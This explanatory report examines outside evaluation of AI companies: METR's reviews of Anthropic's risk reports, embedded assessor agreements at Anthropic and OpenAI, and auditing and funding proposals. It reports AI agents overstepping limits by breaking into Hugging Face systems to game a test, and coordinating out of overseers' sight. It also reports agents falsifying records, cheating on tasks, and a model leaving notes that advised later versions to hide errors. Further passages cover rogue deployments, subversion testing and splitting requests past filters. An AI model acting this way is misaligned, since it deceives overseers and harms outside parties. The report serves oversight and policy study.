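An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points before either document came out. Anthropic's argument relied partly on estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, it had used on Opus 4 than on earlier models. METR could not directly verify those estimates.

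### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic planned to remove some passages from the report before publication and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what the company removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were good, whether its interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It used the same tests on the next sabotage report, in early 2026.

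| Test | Opus 4 report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small cuts on training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research, all marked in place | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Agreed that the cuts prevented misuse or protected commercial secrets | Mostly agreed, but wanted a fuller label on one cut made for "public safety" |
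| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Only the details on computing power and on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered | The missing text had little influence on METR's conclusions |

An outside reader most needs to know whether the hidden passages affected the reviewer's conclusions. If the reviewer says they did not, anyone can check the rest of the argument from the public text, but if they did, the reader has to take the reviewer's word. In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to summarise the information on computing power that it had cut, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

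### Right conclusion, weak evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. METR sent the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but raised two major objections.

One was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. Many used artificial scenarios that the model could recognise, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on METR's own set of long software tasks. This was probably over twice the previous model's rate, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. None of the misbehaviour was severe, but METR thought there might be more that nobody had found.

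METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey and had made few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In response to METR's questions, it then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

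Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what the company first wrote and what it changed under questioning, which they could not do after the 2025 review.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the staff survey more closely. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research dangerously because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model was already passing most of the tests Anthropic had used to measure this, so the company instead asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

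Three of the 16 employees answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

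The survey would have been flawed even with a correct count. Its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50 per cent, so 16 employees who all thought there was a 40 per cent chance would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who thought it impossible. METR wanted an option for chances below 1 per cent, or a space to enter any percentage. It also disliked the wording, because the form stated that employees' answers would help to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and the heading of the key question asked them to list abilities they did not expect to see. METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

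The argument also did not cover the possibility that AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing anyone, by running all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report. A record of public use is better evidence here than it was for the Nimrod, because it comes from the exact model under review. But such a record exists only after a company releases a model, so there is none for a model used only internally.

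Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews but did not, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

In all these reviews, METR looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument and evidence. Anthropic had chosen the dangers to consider and most of the evidence. METR suggested additions, but a reviewer in this position is likely to overlook a danger that nobody has written down.

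METR made its own argument in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how their staff used the models. METR asked what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a command line.

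METR tested the agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check along the way. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess the agents' willingness to do harm, METR collected real incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own evaluations. It gave little weight to artificial tests, the kind of evidence it had criticised in Anthropic's report. METR rated how far each agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or broke limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR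 knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

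METR calls the assessment the most rigorous of its kind, but it does so in a progress report to its donors, so readers can discount the claim. The assessment's scope is still a real advance on the earlier reviews, because METR looked at everything in use inside a company over a period rather than at a single model around the time of its release. METR could therefore cover models that the public had never seen. It also considered evidence that the companies had not selected to support a conclusion.

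METR still depended on the companies for facts it could not observe. Its view that people could monitor the agents' reasoning rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer about Opus 4 in 2025 had concerned much the same subject and turned out to need correcting.

### Working inside the company

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The first step of his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the company, according to *Six évaluateurs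 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology news site Clubic.

The same month, Anthropic announced that it would work with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on testing its models and assessing whether they behave as intended. Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. According to the newsletter Newsroom Test, Accenture has 30,000 professionals in its practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

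Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may well pass that test. But a damaging finding about Claude would make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude to clients, and a test for dependence does not catch that kind of interest.

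On 14 October METR proposed terms for access to AI companies, under which developers would let evaluators interview staff in private, let them publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

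The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic excluded the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though Clubic reports that it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Other METR researchers cannot see the team's material, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

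Worries about leaks have some basis. In an August notice in its *Updates*, METR described two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believed they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic gave up its veto over what this METR team publishes. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Other evaluators have fewer rights under a three-tier system.

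| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic did not place Faculty in a tier, but said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The public is therefore less likely to see criticism from Faculty, the evaluator with the clearest commercial interest in Claude, than from METR.

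SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In that chapter, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, chats with contractors had run without the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Some secrecy about biological weapons is sensible, but Anthropic could redact dangerous details, as it does with METR, and still give up its right to block the whole review.

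### More access, less published evidence

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of a project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had begun the project before the six researchers' arrangement, and Anthropic treats the two as separate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

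METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis of benchmark scores, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Possible reasons are that earlier scores had understated what Anthropic's models could do and that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

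METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By the materiality test, this was far worse than in October 2025, when the only redactions that mattered were a few technical details. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted that material differently, but will not be able to see it.

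Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks. The argument has some force, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help others do it. But it would also justify showing the public less evidence as the findings became more alarming.

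METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, was published the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

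### Bank examiners and the problem of six people

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners in its offices to spot dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades. Six researchers with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to none, but wants people to treat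 it as a pilot.

How much the size of the team matters depends on the kind of problem. Suppose Anthropic has 100 projects that could go seriously wrong, and the six researchers can properly examine 20 of them in a year, chosen at random. They would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a single project, but about a 90 per cent chance of finding a bad practice that had spread to ten. A small team can therefore say something useful about a company's habits, but should be much more careful about declaring that nothing is wrong. The researchers can improve their odds if employees tell them where to look.

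METR needed only two and a half people to estimate how fast Anthropic was moving, and a question from a small team led to a correction in the company's account of how it had trained Opus 4. Neither result shows that METR would find a fault that Anthropic's staff had not noticed and had no reason to mention. Money does not seem to be what prevents a larger team, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator itself, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

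The comparison with banks is weaker on authority than on numbers. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and that can order it to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which cannot order it to do anything. METR has one advantage over US bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential, because it can tell the public its conclusions, including any disagreement with the company.

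## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dispute over what they may publish

METR also worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after a test of the company's AI agents went badly wrong. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of them, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

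### The outside report on the break-in

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

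OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had started in May, and later damage to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them. METR had earlier suggested that such an investigation should cover how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a pattern, but neither was in scope.

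Until then the accounts had come from the companies involved, and the outside report included figures missing from those accounts, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog post. Wijk and colleagues estimated that 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Many had received tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they mainly wanted to learn how the test would mark their answers.

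The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The experts in the Horizon litigation could trust that Fujitsu's error log showed what its engineers had written at the time, but investigators of AI agents may have to check whether the agents have altered the evidence.

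OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could not show how many agents saw the messages and stayed out. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check that the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. This allowed them to report that over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack had joined in.

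Three people could not read all this in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it analysed. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt later wrote that its output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

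METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

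### Three dismissals

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's staff and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the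 company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang feared that other employees would conclude they could be fired for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and called this a "significant breach of trust". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Its official statement did not describe the information or how the three had misused it.

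Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI must be able to dismiss an employee who gives away secrets, even to a safety reviewer, and may have good reasons to keep a disciplinary case private. But whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage staff from talking to reviewers. Employees know that two colleagues say the company objected to their conversations with evaluators, but they do not know which conversations broke the rules. A cautious employee will say less, and a reviewer can't tell whether someone who reports no problems has none to report or is worried about her job. Boeing's delegates had a similar worry, even though they had a regulator behind them.

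Written rules on what staff may tell reviewers, agreed before a review begins, would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to prove. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve open discussion between those researchers and OpenAI staff. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

### How much control the companies wanted

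In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

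Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. A source told Reuters that talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, a week before Anthropic announced METR's new terms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

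Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators expected more openness in future work.

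The Hugging Face investigators had better terms. They could describe the scope and conditions of their work regardless of OpenAI's views, and could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and some of what it cut concerned how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company.

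The investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their drafting and editing decisions. A contract that protects evaluators from censorship does not remove the worry, because the company still decides whether to invite anyone next time. The investigators stood by their findings, but outsiders don't know how the report would have read if its writers had expected to be invited back whatever they wrote.

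### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, and presented the work as part of its commitments under a White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms in a later post.

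| Assessor | Subject | Length | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | Not stated | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Findings, except results on models used only internally |
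| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Transluce's pilot may lead to a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

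Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI had already reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims:

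1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records would be much less reassuring if models could hide such reasoning. Apollo therefore has to test the detection methods as well as look at what they have caught.

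Apollo will get relevant code and training data, the results of training runs along with the models' reasoning where available, and the ability to question partly trained models. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If other employees contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

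OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

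The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### A finding with a caveat

Suppose Apollo is testing the third claim and searches the records of 200,000 agent sessions inside OpenAI without finding any subversion. An approved engineer then mentions that for two months the recording software dropped every session longer than 12 hours, about 5 per cent of the total. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and OpenAI declines. Apollo looks for the missing sessions itself, but the settings from those months no longer exist.

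Apollo can still publish its finding that the sessions it examined showed no subversion. It can add that OpenAI declined to confirm information from an employee, and that Apollo therefore cannot say how complete the records are. It cannot tell readers that the missing sessions were the long ones, so they cannot judge how much the gap matters. If the software had dropped 5 per cent of sessions at random, repeated attempts at subversion would probably have shown up in the rest. But an agent has more time to plan and carry out something harmful in a long session, so the missing 5 per cent may be the most important part.

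The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer may have misremembered and Apollo should not print one person's recollection as fact. It also forces OpenAI either to stand behind a statement or to refuse openly, and a sceptical reader can hold a refusal against the company. But OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that someone has talked. If only a few approved employees know about the recording software, the company can guess who it was, and after the dismissals the engineer might prefer not to mention the problem.

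### Employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that under the November terms the assessors cannot read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another, and only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what reviewers have missed. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team.

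Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He thought embedded reviewers could do their job only with an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside reviewers negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to Mowshowitz, all three former employees think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, and none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. He was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to.

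OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

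Altman's critics are right about the ordinary meaning of the words, since an employee can talk to colleagues without permission and read their messages. OpenAI's defence is better as an argument for starting small. The Hugging Face investigation began with two days and a selected sample, and OpenAI supplied much better data once the investigators showed what was missing. But the investigators could ask for more only within the agreed scope, which never included the message boards that agents had been using since May. A reviewer with an employee's access might have found those boards without knowing to ask about them.

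*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Altman's promise, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It also recommends that assessors cover at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's four agreements cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none is mainly about security controls and permissions, the subject closest to what failed in July.

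## Who should choose and pay the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, much as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat choose the auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. For two years, half of the factories in their study could neither choose nor pay their auditors.

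### False passes in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat plants that could pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditing firm, whose staff sample its wastewater and chimney gases for about a day in each of three seasons. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants in the normal system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

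The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The normal system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied fees to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

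Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the normal system. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had falsely reported passes for another 29 per cent. Under the altered system, false passes fell to about 5 per cent of readings. Auditors tended to place false readings just under the limit, where an inspector was unlikely to take an interest. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of the auditors' figures in the normal system fell in that range, compared with only 19 per cent in the repeat checks.

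Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the researchers did not have to find auditors who were more honest.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the altered system than at plants in the normal one. The cuts were mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for readings many times over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. Part of the difference in average pollution also came from a few very dirty plants in the normal system. When the researchers capped the most extreme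 readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tested random assignment, the central pool, the repeat checks and the accuracy bonus as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the checkers would start colluding with the auditors, and that the results may not apply to other industries.

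Repeat checks would be less useful for AI. An engineering college can sample the same pipe ten days later, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings tested. A repeat check could show that an evaluator had run its tests honestly, but not that they were the right tests.

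Random assignment is also harder with AI. Gujarat had 42 interchangeable auditing firms in the first year, whereas a lottery among AI evaluators might send biosecurity specialists to examine a company's defences against hackers. An AI evaluator may also need months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must learn a client's affairs. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer who depends on the client for work will distort the results in the client's favour. It is much less informative about reviewers who cannot see the evidence, because the Gujarat auditors could have taken the readings whenever they liked.

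### One weak claim

Suppose an AI company says that its filters stop 99 per cent of attempts to get a model's help with a cyberattack. Its staff sent the model 2,000 dangerous requests, and the filters blocked 1,980. Every request was a single message, but attackers can split a job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. In a trial the company has not published, its staff split 100 jobs this way, and the filters stopped only 60.

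Most proposals for outside review of AI would have someone check a claim like this, but they differ on who chooses and pays that person.

| Proposal | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | The company, on standard terms | Not settled |
| Pooled fund | The fund | AI companies, through the fund |
| Licensed verification organisations | The company, from a licensed list | The company |
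| Direct government testing | The government | Taxpayers or the industry |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the company chooses | The insurer, out of premiums |

### Auditing at four levels

Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They want private auditors to examine whole companies rather than single models, and to state which of the four levels each audit reached. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

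| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor works from | Would it expose the weak claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Its own tests of the model, and mostly the company's word for the rest | Only if the auditor thinks of splitting up jobs |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and a rerun of some company tests | Probably, if the auditor looks at the right records |
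| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Any system, record or employee | Almost certainly |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Yes, even if the company tried to hide the trial |

They recommend the lowest level for every frontier company and, soon, the next level for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest level. An auditor at that level could truthfully report finding no serious weakness in the filters. If the report also stated the level, readers would know that the auditor had relied heavily on what the company said.

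The main objection is that the plan leaves the choice of auditor with the company. Brundage and colleagues would not let an auditor's pay depend on the result, a lead auditor own shares in the company, or an auditing firm do consulting for a client it audits. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty would be hard to fit within the last rule, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, sells services built on Claude. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income, and note that rules for financial auditors often set the threshold for concern at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. They concede that an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They do not recommend a way of paying auditors, but asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

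They reply that a public-backed body could oversee the auditors, as one does for the accountants who audit listed US companies, and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw accreditation, but that did little good while nobody repeated the measurements. An oversight body for AI would have to redo some audits, not just read them.

Many of the people who wrote the plan have an interest in private auditing because they work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage himself, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes auditing. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verification, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit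 institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage told Fortune that companies buying AI might demand audits before they trust a product, so developers might pay for reviews even without a law. These buyers would care whether the model works and is secure, but they have less reason to worry about harm to people who are not their customers.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a scheme closer to the Gujarat experiment. Each frontier AI company would pay a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, into a fund. At the time this would have been about $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest companies, roughly what large listed companies pay for financial audits. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and would move them to another company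 after a set period. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, $10 million would buy up to ten audits at the second level.

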